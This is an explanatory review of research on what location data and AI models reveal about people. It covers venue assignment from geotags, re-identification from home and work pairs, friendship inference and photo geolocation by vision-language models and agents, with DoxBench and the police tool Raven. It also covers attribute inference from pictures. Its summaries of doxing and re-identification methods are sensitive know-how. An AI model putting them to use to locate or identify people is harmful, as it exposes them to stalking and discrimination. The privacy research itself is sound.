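*POIFormer* (Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues, 2025) puts typical GPS errors at 2 to 20 metres and notes that a dense city centre can have over 50 venues within 100 metres of a point. If those venues are evenly spread, about three fall within LPAuditor's 25-metre radius, since a circle with a quarter of the radius has a sixteenth of the area. Picking the nearest venue is unreliable. In the GPS tracks used in *Personalized Visited-POI Assignment to Individual Raw GPS Trajectories* (2019), the venue the person had visited was rarely the nearest and ranked 15th by distance on average.

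Researchers still use the nearest-venue rule for statistics about whole cities. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) assigns each phone's stop to the closest venue within 100 metres, and its public transport totals match independent ridership records well. Errors can partly cancel out in a total, but if software wrongly places Marek in an addiction clinic, errors about other people don't correct the claim about him.

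More information can help narrow down which place a person visited. Saxena and colleagues' system also considers the time of day, the length of the stay and the person's other visits, so it can treat a coffee shop as a less likely explanation for a late-night stop. Similar reasoning would rule out a clinic visit by Marek if the clinic is closed at weekends. But a single geotagged post doesn't show how long the person stayed, and most sensitive clusters consist of one post.

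Correctly identifying a venue doesn't show why the person was there. Someone in a cancer ward may be a patient, a patient's brother or a nurse, and someone in a cathedral may be a tourist. In LPAuditor's most convincing cases, the tweet's text explains the visit and the coordinates add detail. One user complained about their doctor, and the coordinates pointed to the office of a mental health professional. Another complained about blood tests in a tweet sent from a rehab centre. Drakonakis and colleagues present these as anecdotes and did not count how often such cases occur.

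Interpreting a user's visits is therefore much less reliable than finding their home. LPAuditor usually picks the right home cluster, but for most of the sensitive clusters, nobody can tell whether the user went inside. This uncertainty offers limited protection because some adversaries do not need to be sure. Drakonakis and colleagues give the example of an insurer deciding whether to adjust a customer's premium. Such an insurer might raise Marek's premium because of where he drinks coffee.

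### How few people share the same places

An inferred illness does more harm when it is linked to a named person, and the places in a location history can help identify that person. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge counted how many American workers share the same combination of home area and workplace area. They call the workers who share a combination an anonymity set, and a set of one means that the combination is unique. Their data covered 103 million workers in 42 states.

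| Area known for both home and workplace | Median size of the set | Size for the most exposed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Census block (in cities, usually a city block) | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (roughly a ZIP code) | 21 | 3 or fewer |
| County | 34,980 | 446 or fewer |

Knowing both where someone lives and where they work narrows down who they could be far more than knowing either place alone. The median tract is home to 1,479 workers, but typically only 21 people share both a home tract and a work tract. People who commute to another area are easier to single out than those who work near home, and 94% of the workers lived and worked in different tracts.

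Golle and Partridge used synthetic records, which the Census Bureau generates to imitate the real ones without exposing anyone. Three separately generated versions gave nearly identical results. A bigger limitation for geotagged posts is that the adversary must identify both the home and the workplace correctly, and LPAuditor often picked the wrong workplace.

A location history can single a person out even without their home and work locations. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded only to the nearest antenna and times to the hour. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helps little, because uniqueness falls only as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution.

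People seem to remain easy to single out in large location datasets, contrary to critics who argued that they look unique only because such datasets are small. One critic estimated that four points would single out just 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) measured uniqueness in increasingly large samples and found that four points still singled out 98% of people in a sample of a million. Extrapolating to 60 million people with a statistical model gave 93%. The true figure could be well below that, because the 93% depends on the model. But the paper also proves that uniqueness falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows, which gives a minimum for 60 million people of 22% with four points and 87% with five.

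Singling someone out means finding the one record that matches the four points, and that record may have no name on it. Farzanehfar and colleagues mention geotagged tweets as one possible source of the points. Suppose a company sells phone location records without names, and Hanne's is among them. Four of her harmless public geotags could be enough to pick out her record, which would then show everywhere else she went, including a clinic she never posted about.

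Finding the name behind a location record used to be slow. In 2007, Krumm identified 5% of his drivers by name using a phone directory. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave AI agents simulated location tracks built around the real homes and workplaces of 43 consenting people in Switzerland. The agents named 19 of the people, 18 of them correctly, averaging $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The researchers' own searches had suggested that only 25 of the 43 could be named. The test was easier than working from posts, because the tracks had clear clusters at the true home and workplace, and 33 of the participants appeared by name on a company website.

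### Who else was there

A location history can also reveal friendships when compared with other people's. In 2010 the computer scientist David Crandall and colleagues tested this on Flickr by dividing the world into squares roughly 100 kilometres across and counting, for each pair of users, the squares where both had taken a photo within a day of each other. Pairs with two shared squares had about a 1% probability of being Flickr contacts, roughly 100 times the rate for all pairs, and those with five had a probability of about 60%.

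Even squares this large, which can hold millions of people, can reveal a connection between two people. Two strangers in the same city match in only one square, however often they both take photos there. To match in five squares, they must both take photos in five different parts of the world, within a day of each other each time, and people who do that have often travelled together. This inference doesn't require knowing which building either person entered, so it doesn't matter if the coordinates can't distinguish a clinic from the building next door.

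Gizmodo's *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* points out that the photos need not show any people, since pictures of landmarks are enough. It quotes Crandall as doubting that people who know their locations are public realise this can reveal their friends. Crandall also said that concerts weaken the method, because thousands of strangers upload photos from the same ones. The ground truth is imprecise too, because a Flickr contact may be someone the user has never met, and real friends may not have linked their accounts.

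### Hashtags instead of coordinates

All of these inferences start from recorded locations. In *Tagvisor*, Zhang, Humbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether an adversary could instead locate a post from its hashtags. They collected about 240,000 Instagram posts from New York, Los Angeles and London in which users had tagged the venue. They trained a classifier on most of the posts and used it to predict the venues of the rest from the hashtags alone.

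The classifier named the exact venue for 70% of posts in New York (498 possible venues) and 76% in both Los Angeles (268) and London (141). Always guessing the most popular venue would have been right about 5% of the time. The classifier correctly placed one post at the Highline Ballroom, a New York music venue, from #pancakesandwhiskey and tags about music and photography. It can learn such associations from other people's posts, even when few readers would recognise the venue from the tags.

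The classifier was more accurate when its training data included other posts by the same person. For users with no posts in the training data, accuracy fell to between 56 and 62%. Zhang and colleagues treat these users as a stand-in for cautious people who never share a location. The stand-in is imperfect because everyone in the data had tagged at least 20 posts with a venue, and people who avoid location tags may also choose vaguer hashtags.

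Hiding two of a New York post's hashtags, or replacing them with similar ones, reduced accuracy to below 20%, even for posts with ten hashtags. But an adversary who expected such swaps could train a classifier on altered posts and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Hashtags can be more useful to an adversary than coordinates because they can identify a specific venue, while coordinates may only point to a spot outside several. But the classifier could only choose from a fixed list, and the researchers had dropped every venue with fewer than 50 check-ins, a number that a private address would rarely reach. Hanne's home would not be on the list, so the classifier would have to match a photo from her kitchen to a bar, a park or some other public place.

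## Can a model place a photo that has no geotag?

The hashtag classifier could only choose a venue from its list. Image geolocation uses what a photo shows to estimate where the photographer was, which can in principle be anywhere on Earth. Software does this by comparing the photo with pictures whose locations are known, assigning it to a cell on a world map, or reasoning from clues such as signs, buildings and plants. Some systems combine these methods.

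### Matching, map cells and clues

Matching needs a large store of geotagged pictures. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. It does the same with the new photo, finds the stored picture with the closest list, and gives that picture's location. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) notes that matching works well for landmarks but is difficult on a world scale, where the store becomes huge and distant places can look alike. Matching could place the view from Hanne's kitchen window precisely, but only if the store held a picture of her street.

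A map-cell classifier can place a photo without a training picture of the same spot. Researchers divide the Earth into cells and train a network on geotagged photos to predict which cell a new photo comes from. The network can learn what roofs and road edges look like in a region, then recognise that style in a village missing from its training photos. The size of the cells limits its precision. If the answer is the centre of a square cell 10 km wide, the true location can be about 7 km away. Smaller cells would be more precise, but many would contain too few photos to learn from.

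GeoCLIP, a system from 2023, combines the two ideas. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, describe how it works. One network turns a photo into a list of numbers **p**, and another turns a pair of coordinates into a list **l** of the same length. Training on 4.72 million geotagged pictures makes the two lists similar when the photo comes from that location. To place a new photo, GeoCLIP scores it against many candidate locations and picks the highest score:

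$$s = \frac{\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{l}}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{l} \rVert}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If a photo's list is (0.8, 0.6), a town with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a town with (1, 0) scores 0.80, so GeoCLIP would return the first town.

Vision-language models can reason in words about the clues in a photo to work out where it was taken. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo that looks down on a shopping street. The model read the names of three chains, one of them only faintly visible. The buildings and red kerbs suggested an American suburb, and the model concluded that the three chains stood together in one district of Austin, Texas. It also named an apartment building as the place where the photographer stood. Only the combination of signs pointed to Austin, since each one could have come from many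 cities.

Shi and colleagues also counted which clues Google's Gemini 3 Flash mentioned when it got the location right. It mentioned signs for 69% of the photos it placed within a kilometre, small street fixtures for 66% and architecture for 56%. For photos it placed only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). The researchers conclude that broad scenery reveals the region and small, distinctive details reveal the street. That seems plausible, but they left out the wrong guesses, so signs may have been just as common in the photos the model misplaced. A model's written explanation may also differ from what produced its answer.

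Covering up a clue is a more direct test. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, and the model identified the church. When they covered its steel cross, the model could name only the city. But removing one clue doesn't always help. In an example from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model still placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, after the researchers had erased its most distinctive shopfront.

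The history begins with IM2GPS, a matching system that James Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008. In 2016, PlaNet treated the problem as a choice between map cells. By the time GeoCLIP appeared, researchers were finding that general vision-language models such as GPT-4V could also locate photos without special training. Progress is easiest to follow on Im2GPS3k, a set of 3,000 Flickr photos. According to a comparison in *SpotAgent* (2026), a matching method from 2017 placed 7.2% of them within a kilometre, and G3, a 2024 system that adds a vision-language model to matching, placed 16.7%. SpotAgent itself placed 14.1% without matching. Grainge and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a general model, placed 19.1%. The share has less than tripled since 2017, perhaps because many of these photos show nothing that could identify a street.

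### DoxBench: models against ordinary people

Many of the photos in the older test sets show landmarks, which people rarely need to keep private. Luo and colleagues therefore built DoxBench, named after "doxing", the publication of someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. It contains 500 photos they took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, including San Francisco, Sacramento and San Diego. They staged more than 100 scenes, posing for selfies and making sure details such as house numbers and licence plates were visible. Because the photos were new, the models could not have memorised them during training.

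DoxBench sorts its photos into three levels of risk:

- Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from any home.
- Level 2 photos show a home or the area right next to it, such as a fenced yard, with no identifiable person.
- Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at a home.

A separate group of 46 photos shows the surroundings mainly through reflections, such as one in a car door. It was inspired by the case of a stalker who located a Japanese singer from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

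Luo and colleagues tested 11 models but report them as 13 because they ran two of them in two modes. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The recruits could search the internet but had less than six months' experience locating photos. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, a threshold from California's privacy law. The table gives the results for a single guess per photo.

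| Guesser | Photos answered | Within 1,850 feet (all photos) | Median error (answered photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| o3 | 80.8% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 13.8% | 6.1 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |

The median errors are misleading because they leave out the photos that a model did not answer. GPT-4o's median of 0.4 km is less than a tenth of Gemini's, but it covers only the 13% of photos that GPT-4o answered, presumably the easy ones. The people attempted nearly every photo, so their median of 37 km includes hard photos that the models could skip. According to an appendix, the models' distances also exclude outliers, which makes the models look even better.

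The share within 1,850 feet is a fairer comparison, since an unanswered photo counts as a miss. By that measure, Gemini was right more than three times as often as the people, and GPT-4o was no better than them. But paid volunteers may not try very hard, and the test included no experts.

Luo and colleagues also combine the answer rate and the errors into a single score called GLARE, which measures how much an answer narrows the search. If *p* is the share of photos answered and *A* is the Earth's land area, then

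$$\text{GLARE} = H(p) + p \cdot \log_2 \left( \frac{A}{\pi \, d_{\text{median}} \, d_{\text{mean}}} \right)$$

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the area left to search. *H(p)* adds at most one bit for whether the model answers at all. Gemini scores 17.0 bits and the people 13.1 (the paper multiplies these values by 100). This difference of about four bits means Gemini's answers leave roughly a fifteenth of the area that the people's answers do. Knowing only that the photo comes from California, which covers about 1/370 of the world's land, accounts for about 8.5 of the bits. An adversary who already knows Hanne's town would gain far fewer bits from the model than its full score.

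A circle with a radius of 1,850 feet covers about one square kilometre, which in a dense city can contain thousands of homes. Luo and colleagues also counted how often a model named the right census block, which still doesn't identify a particular home. o3 did so for 34 photos and Gemini for 32, or about 7% each.

Photos taken at homes were also harder to place than selfies taken elsewhere. On average, the share of guesses within 1,850 feet was 11.1 percentage points lower at Level 2 than at Level 1, and another 2.8 points lower at Level 3. For reflections, the share was only 3.5%. Luo and colleagues treat this decline as support for their risk levels, because difficulty rises with the severity of the threat. The decline is also fairly good news, since the models did worst on the pictures that could do the most lasting harm. It probably occurs because selfies in town tend to have shops and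 street signs behind them, while a suburban front yard looks like thousands of others.

Real photos of homes may be even harder to place, because the researchers deliberately included house numbers and other clues. They also excluded private interiors for legal and ethical reasons, so DoxBench can't show what a model could infer from a photo like the one of Hanne's kitchen.

To check whether the results extend beyond California, Luo and colleagues tested 50 Google Street View scenes from American cities including New York, Boston and Columbus. The average share of photos placed within 1,850 feet was 19.6%, slightly better than in California. o3 placed 16% that precisely on its own and 34% when it could search the internet, but those percentages represent only 8 and 17 photos. The researchers also reran a small sample of photos that o3 had failed on, this time with search and zoom, and the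 number it placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. Some of that improvement might have come from simply trying again, because they had picked photos on which the first attempt went badly.

### Why scores differ so much between photo sets

Grainge and colleagues measured much higher scores for models of the same period in PRIV-LOC, a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute and a British research council. They tested 25 models on four sets of photos. On a set that resembles social media posts, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos within a kilometre, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each placed 60%. All the scores on this set are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 photos. If so, the top three models are effectively tied, and the true figure for any of them could easily be ten points higher or lower.

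The same models did badly on street views from around the world. GPT-4.1 was again the best, but it placed only 11.6% of them within 100 km of their true location. A 100 km radius covers 10,000 times the area of a 1 km radius, so the gap in performance is even larger than the difference between the two percentages.

Grainge and colleagues think the likely cause is the models' training data rather than their design. They also suggest that the models are better at recognising places centred on people than at geography in general. Their test can't rule out the simpler explanation that text in the images helped. About 85% of the social-media-like images contain text, and a legible shop name would make a photo easier to place whether or not it showed people.

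Models can sometimes place street views fairly well. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, found median errors below 300 km for many general models on Street View images. Xu and colleagues tested models on 600 street views from 60 cities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 67% of them but the right street for only 5%. On 172 DoxBench photos (the Level 1 photos and the reflections), the same model got the city right less often (45%) but the street more often (12%). o3 also did worse on cities and better on streets with the DoxBench photos.

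City boundaries may explain part of this. In greater Los Angeles, a guess that is wrong by a few kilometres can land in a different city, and Luo and colleagues scored 97% of Gemini's answers as being in the right metropolitan area. The street results fit Shi and colleagues' finding that general scenery can be enough to recognise a large city, but naming the street takes a sign or some other small detail. The DoxBench photographers deliberately included such details.

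The 61% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model could locate Hanne's home from her photos. If she photographs her breakfast in cafés with the menu in view, a model might place many of those photos within a kilometre. That would reveal where she eats, but somebody would still have to work out where she lives.

### Agents and newer models

All the models in the PRIV-LOC and DoxBench tests date from 2025 or earlier, and an adversary can do more than ask one model one question. The GEO-Detective system is an *agent*, meaning a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools. It first estimates how hard a photo is to place. For difficult photos, it can isolate the informative parts, run an image search for similar pictures, and read the web pages where those pictures appear. The image search reintroduces matching, using the web as the database.

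Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with plain o3 on 1,000 Flickr photos, which they had sorted by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Photos | Right city: o3 alone | Right city: agent | No answer: o3 alone | No answer: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 269 | 58.0% | 63.2% | 21.9% | 18.6% |
| Moderate | 281 | 30.2% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Difficult | 349 | 9.7% | 11.7% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Very difficult | 97 | 8.2% | 9.3% | 55.7% | 28.9% |

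Neither system placed any of the remaining four photos. Over the whole set, these percentages come to about 283 correct cities for o3 alone and 301 for the agent. The two systems differ most in how often they answer. On difficult photos, the agent answered an extra 23% of the time but named the right city only 2% more often and the right country 5% more often. Most of the additional answers must have been wrong, even about the country. An adversary who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may be worse off with the agent, because o3 alone gives no answer more often when it can't place a photo.

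Even the modest gain may not carry over to photos like Hanne's. The test photos came from a public Flickr collection, so an image search might find the original page, with its location. A photo she shared only with friends has no such page. On DoxBench, the agent helped with difficult photos but sometimes did worse when clues conflicted, as with an American house in a British style. All the systems did poorly on that benchmark, typically naming the right city less than 24% of the time.

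Newer models do better on ordinary photos. For *Not Where You Think*, published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world and removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 km. Its median error was 9.2 km, but a few guesses on the wrong continent raised the mean to 521 km. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, placed 17.0% within a kilometre and had a median error of 28.9 km. Each photo cost less than 20 cents to analyze.

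These results depend heavily on the method, which has the model list clues and then narrow the location from country to street, searching the web along the way. When simply asked for the location, GPT-5-mini placed only 7.6% of the photos within a kilometre, less than half as many as with the full method. Adding only web search raised this to 11.1%. A curious acquaintance who uploads one of Hanne's photos and asks where it is would probably get results closer to the lower figures, while a determined adversary could get the higher ones.

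The 25.7% may be too high, because about 60% of the photos came from two public collections and some may have been in the models' training data. Some readable signs also remained in the photos, as the clue counts show. The figure may also be too low, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are small, cheap models, and the strongest models of 2026 might well do better. The Bellingcat test, which used unpublished photos, gave similar results, with several models placing at least 19% within a kilometre.

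A model that can place photos well may still score low on a test. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash placed only 20.7% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 km, compared with 37.8% for GPT-5.2. The same Gemini model placed 58.5% within 25 km for Shi and colleagues. In the lower-scoring test, it came within 2,000 km for just 29% of photos, which would be strange for a model that can often find the right street. It probably gave no usable answer for most of them.

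Larger models from 2026 appear in Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, although the images are street views and not users' photos. The test is based on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a Street View scene is. Mao and colleagues gave 23 models scenes in which they could turn the camera, zoom and move along the road. A guess that is *d* kilometres off scores about

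$$5000 \cdot e^{-d/1492}$$

so a perfect guess earns 5,000 points. In 42 rounds from the game's world finals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The comparison is uneven in both directions. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map, and picking the better of two players flatters the human side. Still, the best human players were ahead of every model, whereas the non-experts in DoxBench were well behind the best ones.

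Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it could look around but not move, scoring 4,646 points (about 110 km off). This suggests that strong models can get most of what they need from one spot, as they would have to with a photo, although a single panorama shows much more than a snapshot. When asked which street the scene was on, the five models that were best at naming places got only three to five of 11 right. Many weaker scores came from models that ran out of steps or declined to guess. Of all attempts at the championship rounds, 46% earned no points, mostly for these reasons.

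### Raven and the matching of interiors

DoxBench leaves out private rooms, and the photos in *Not Where You Think* are all outdoors. The police tool Raven, however, can match one interior photo to a specific home. Its maker, Graylark Technologies, previously sold it as GeoSpy, and Cox reports that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have bought access.

According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), the company trained GeoSpy on millions of images from around the world to recognise features such as architecture and soil. Raven adds a search of building interiors. It picks out distinctive details in a photo and tries to match them to the same property in online listings, even if the listing has different pictures.

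The claims about how well Raven works come mainly from the company. Its chief executive, Daniel Heinen, posted a demonstration of a regional search that started from a photo of a washing machine and dryer. He wrote that Raven can turn an unidentified room into a lead that human trafficking investigators can "verify and pursue". Because the seller chose the demonstration, it can show that the tool sometimes works but not how often it fails. Journalists at 404 Media, which published Cox's report, confirmed that the text in Raven's results includes direct quotes from listings on Airbnb and Vrbo, another short-term rental site. This is good evidence of where the data comes from, but TechSpot's account includes no measurement of accuracy.

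The listings also limit what Raven can find. TechSpot notes that Raven appears to work only for certain properties. If Hanne's landlord once advertised her flat with photos of the kitchen, a matching system could find it even though she never posted her address and her window shows only sky. She may not know the advertisement exists, and changing her own posts would not remove it.

If nobody has ever listed the flat, any match must be wrong. Similarly, the rules for geotags picked Marek's parent's house because his own apartment was not among the candidates. Even for listed homes, a large store produces false matches. If a search covers 100,000 homes and wrongly accepts only one unrelated home in 50,000, it will return about two wrong homes on average, alongside the right one if the store contains it. Many rental flats have the same kitchen units and washing machine, so the real rate of false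 matches could be much higher. Police who treat a match as a lead can check it before they act, as Heinen suggests. A stalker might act without checking. When GeoSpy was open to the public, some people on the company's own chat server asked for help with stalking women. Graylark then restricted the tool to businesses and governments.

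## What else can models infer from ordinary pictures?

A photo of Hanne's kitchen can reveal facts unrelated to its location. A letter on the fridge might name her clinic, and somebody could guess her income from the furniture. Researchers first measured how well AI models make such inferences from text. In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles. It matched 97.8% of the labels for sex and 86.2% of those for location, but only 62.5% of those for income, its weakest result. A year later, an overlapping team, Tömekçe and colleagues, ran a similar test on pictures.

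### The first test on pictures

Tömekçe and colleagues sampled images from Reddit forums on subjects such as bedrooms, dogs and travel. They wanted pictures that users post without thinking of them as personal, and mostly avoided ones that showed people.

The researchers labelled each image themselves with whatever they could reliably infer about the person who posted it. They could search the internet, for example to identify a building, but could not use anything else from the person's profile. They then read the person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. For example, if a bedroom looked middle-income but its owner's comments suggested a high income, they dropped the income label.

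This left 554 labels for eight attributes. For each label, the researchers showed a model the image and asked about the labeled attribute. GPT-4V, the strongest of the seven models tested, matched the label 77.6% of the time.

| Attribute | Labels | Matched by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Where the person lives | 77 | 87.0% |
| Where the picture was taken | 92 | 79.3% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
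| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |

For places, the scoring counts an answer with the right country as a match, even if the label names a city. When GPT-4V also had to get the city or state right, its score for where people live fell from 87.0% to 58.4%, and its score for where the picture was taken fell from 79.3% to 34.8%. Applying the stricter rule to both attributes would lower the overall score from 77.6% to about 66%.

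The 69.2% score for marital status is also weaker than it sounds. It represents just 18 correct answers out of 26, and the only question was whether the person had a partner, which a coin toss would get right half the time.

Only 54 of the 554 labels come from images that show any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V matched 88.9% of those and 76.4% of the other 500. Some gap is expected because 31 of the 54 labels are for sex or age, which a body part can give away. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) makes the same point about first-person video, where the wearer's hands can reveal their gender, race and age. But the gap is fairly small, so keeping yourself out of the picture did little to stop GPT-4V from agreeing with the person who labelled it.

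### Pictures that reveal nothing

Every label in this test is something a careful person could infer from the image, so the 77.6% measures how often GPT-4V agrees with such a person. It doesn't cover images from which nobody could know the answer, because the model was never tested on those.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an adversary has 1,000 photos of rooms, and that a careful person could infer the owner's education from 50 of them, say from a college pennant on the wall. A model that scores 78% on a test like this one would get 39 of those 50 right, but the test doesn't measure what it does with the other 950. If it answers "can't tell" for all of them, the adversary has 50 answers, 39 of them right. If it guesses and is right 30% of the time, the adversary has 1,000 answers, only 324 of them right.

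The test can even penalise caution. Gemini-Pro, a Google model from 2023, matched only 52.3% of the labels for sex, largely because it often replied that it could not infer anyone's sex from a picture with no person in it. Tömekçe and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability. That may be right for these images, in which a human had found clues, but the same reply would be correct for a photo of a bare table.

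It is also unclear how many of the labels are true. The paper describes the comment check both as keeping labels that the comments confirm and as keeping labels that they do not contradict. If the second description is accurate, a guess about the income of someone who never mentions money would have stayed in the data untested.

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, came closer to testing models on pictures that reveal nothing. They took 8,000 images from an older collection of Flickr photos and asked three small open models whether each image showed each of 67 private attributes, such as a person's age or hair colour. The models didn't have to say what the age or colour was. The researchers then compared the answers with those of the collection's human annotators.

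The models rarely missed an attribute that the annotator had marked, but they often reported attributes that the annotator had not. To find out whether these extra reports were correct, Hrynenko and colleagues took the five attributes on which the models agreed with each other most. For each, they checked 50 images in which all three models reported the attribute and the annotator did not. The table shows four of the five attributes.

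| Attribute | Images on which all three models agreed | Reported by the models but not the annotator | Models right, in the 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 5,875 | 523 | 64% |
| Gender | 5,810 | 382 | 18% |
| Hair colour | 5,636 | 395 | 22% |
| Partly visible face | 5,407 | 1,819 | 40% |

For age group, the models had mostly spotted something the annotator missed, which is plausible because each annotator reviewed about 7,000 images. For gender, the models were usually wrong. They reported a gender for statues, drawings and dolls, and for people whose gender was impossible to tell. If the 50 checked images are typical, all three models wrongly reported a visible gender in about 310 images, or one in 19. The rate for any single model is probably higher, because these counts exclude every image on which the models disagreed.

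Labeling a doll as female harms nobody, but the same kind of mistake could matter if software builds a profile from pictures of someone's home and treats the face on a poster as the owner's. Three models made the same error, which also shows that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Similarly, two rules for finding Marek's home both gave his parent's house instead.

These were small models, with 4 to 11 billion parameters, and one of the three did much better than the other two. Larger models may be less easily fooled by statues.

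### Videos from people who took part

Labels based on strangers' guesses can't show whether a model is right about the person. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recruiting 58 people in China and collecting 508 everyday videos that the participants had made and already published online. The participants could presumably supply the true answers themselves.

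The researchers asked several models for seven facts about each video's creator. Most of the questions were multiple choice, with two options for gender, six each for age and income, and 22 for occupation. They also paid 60 people to answer the same questions about ten videos each. The models and the people could answer "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a "superhuman" ability to infer private facts. In their most striking result, GPT-4o-mini got 77% of its answers about occupation right, while the human raters got 30%. However, the study excludes "unknown" responses when it calculates accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini responded "unknown" 96.5% of the time, so it named the right occupation in fewer than 3% of all cases.

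The next table gives a fuller comparison for qwen-vl-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answered more readily. The last column shows the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of questions it answered.

| Fact | People: right when they answered | Model: right when it answered | Model: "unknown" | Model: right out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 79% | 26% | 59% |
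| Age | 56% | 50% | 19% | 40% |
| Education | 38% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Income | 23% | 18% | 26% | 14% |
| Location | 31% | 37% | 26% | 28% |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% | 24% | 27% |

The people answered every question except on location, where they skipped a third. Counting all questions, they beat the model on everything but location, where they got about 21% right.

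That comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the people got some of their score by guessing. If qwen-vl-max had guessed at random on the gender questions it didn't answer, it would have scored about 72%, higher than the people did. Random guesses on age would not have closed the gap. Some other models did better than qwen-vl-max on particular facts, and taking the best model for each fact puts models slightly ahead of people on education, income and occupation too. "Superhuman" still seems too strong a word for such mixed results.

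The human raters were also easy to beat. They were 23 years old on average, and people who watched the same video agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. About 52% of the true answers for marital status were "single", so a rater who gave that answer every time would have beaten the group's 48%. The raters' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. If each video had six raters, as the paper says, the 60 people can have seen only about 100 of the 508 videos, so they and the models were not tested on the same set.

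A model that rarely answers can still be useful to an adversary who has many targets and doesn't mind missing most of them. Qwen2.5-vl-72b, another Alibaba model, was right about gender 88% of the time while answering fewer than half of the questions. But a high "unknown" rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are accurate. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full videos, it gave no answer on marital status for 81% of them and got only 10% of the rest right.

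Seeing the person raised the models' average accuracy from 12% in videos that showed somebody less than a fifth of the time to 39% in videos that showed somebody nearly throughout. The 12% is far below the 76.4% that GPT-4V scored on Reddit images without people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the video questions had more options and the 12% may count "unknown" as wrong. But a good part of the difference is probably because nobody had selected the videos for containing an answer.

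The subject of a video also mattered. Models got the creator's age right for 80% of fashion videos, but for only about 22% of pet or travel videos. This suggests that a model could infer much less about Hanne's age from photos of her breakfast and cat than from a photo of what she is wearing.

### Read, linked or guessed

Accuracy also depends on the evidence for an inference. A model may read a fact directly, for example from a letter on the fridge. It may infer the fact from something strongly linked to it, such as a team's flag that suggests which state somebody is from. Or it may rely on a stereotype, such as guessing somebody's income from their sofa.

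Reading text in a photo seems to be the easiest of these. In one of Tömekçe and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V placed a kitchen in the United States from its appliances, then selected a document lying there for a close-up, which showed a Colorado tax filing. Such close-ups raised GPT-4V's accuracy in naming the city or state of residence from 58.4% to 64.9%, a gain of five labels out of 77.

Models still make many mistakes when they read text in images. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on images that contained private details such as names, card numbers and medical information. When asked to copy out the sensitive content exactly, GPT-5 succeeded 48% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 43% and 44% of the time. These scores understate how well the models can read, because a refusal or a single wrong digit counts as a failure.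 Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may read small or blurred text better.

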